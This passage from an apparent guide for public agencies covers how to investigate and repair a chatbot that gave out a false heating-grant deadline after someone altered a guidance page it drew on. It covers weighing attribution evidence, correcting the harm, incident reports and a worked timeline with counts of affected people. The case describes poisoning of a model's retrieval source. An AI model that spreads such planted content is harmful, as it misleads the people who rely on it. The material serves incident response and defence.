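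| The edits share an author, login or time | One team updated many pages on the same day |
| The change falls outside the legislative calendar | An editor corrected an old misprint, or a court changed the rule |
| One party gains | Almost any change to a rule benefits somebody |
| All the errors favour the same side | One official misread a rule and repeated the mistake |

The strength of the last sign can be roughly estimated. Suppose six altered figures all loosen limits on the same industry. If honest errors were independent and equally likely to loosen or tighten a limit, the chance of all six loosening limits would be (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6 percent. But if one person changed all six figures because they misread a definition, the changes count as a single error and this calculation doesn't apply.

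Similar wording is not enough to attribute a manipulated document to a group. Anyone can use a language model to write fluent official prose, and two documents may match because their authors used the same model or template. A campaign's slogans are also public, so an honest official may have quoted them, or a rival may have copied them to cast suspicion on the group. Login records, upload logs, payments and messages that connect a person to the change are much stronger evidence. Even proof of payment can leave doubt about whether the payer knew of the deception, as it did with the broadband companies in the net neutrality case.

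The agency should publish only what it has established. The evidence may show only that someone used a publishing account to change the deadline on 2 December, with no legal basis. The agency should pass any suspicion about who did it to the police or its own investigators.

### Correcting the harm

A correction should state the wrong answer, the right rule and what the person can still do. Scammers may imitate it, so it shouldn't ask for a login or bank details. It can direct people to the department's website without including a link.

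The remedy depends on what the law allows. In the invented heating grant example, the regulation lets the department accept late applications, so officials can extend the period themselves. If a statute fixes the deadline, they may need the legislature to act. An agency with discretion over penalties can cancel those its chatbot caused. It shouldn't require a screenshot as proof when its own log contains the answer. Tenants and workers harmed because someone else relied on the chatbot will learn of the error only from a public notice.

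A public incident report should give the false claim, the dates, the number of answers affected, the cause as far as the agency knows it, and the repairs. It can leave out details that would help someone repeat the attack. The agency can also submit the report to a public collection such as the AI Incident Database, so that other operators can look for the same claim in their own knowledge bases.

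### From the complaint to the corrected answers

The response to the heating grant complaint might run as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 December | Someone changes the deadline on the guidance page, and an automatic summary copies it overnight |
| 12 January, 10:05 | The caseworker reports the two calls |
| 10:40 | The team has saved the answers, logs and snapshot |
| 10:55 | The chatbot gives a fixed answer, and the guidance page carries a correction |
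| 14:30 | Replays identify the guidance page and the summary |
| 17:00 | A lawyer finds no amendment, and the edit record leads to the account of an official who was on leave that day |
| 13 January | The team restores the page, rewrites the summary, clears stored answers and compares the store with a fresh index |
| 14 January | None of 300 test answers gives the false date, so the topic reopens |
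| 15 January | The department messages the people it can reach and publishes a notice |
| 31 January | The legal deadline passes |
| 12 February | The department publishes its incident report |
| 28 February | The extra period for late applications ends |

The official's absence suggests that someone else used the account, but it doesn't identify that person or establish that a group was involved.

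To work out whom to contact, the team searches the log for answers that drew on either false passage and finds 1,200. A text search shows that 300 of them gave 31 March as the deadline. Staff read the other 900, which takes about 15 hours at one a minute, and find 24 more that gave the date in other words, such as "the end of March". Of these 324 false answers, 34 went to people who had already received one:

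300 + 24 − 34 = 290 people

The department can message the 174 people who were signed in, but has no address for the other 116. If it had kept its logs for only 30 days, it would have had records for 30 of the 41 days. Assuming questions were spread evenly over the period, it would have missed about 78 of the 290 people.

The altered page was also public and had 9,000 visits in those 41 days. Most people who saw the false date probably never asked the chatbot, and the department has no list of them. The department therefore accepts applications until 28 February from anyone who says they relied on the wrong date, wherever they read it.
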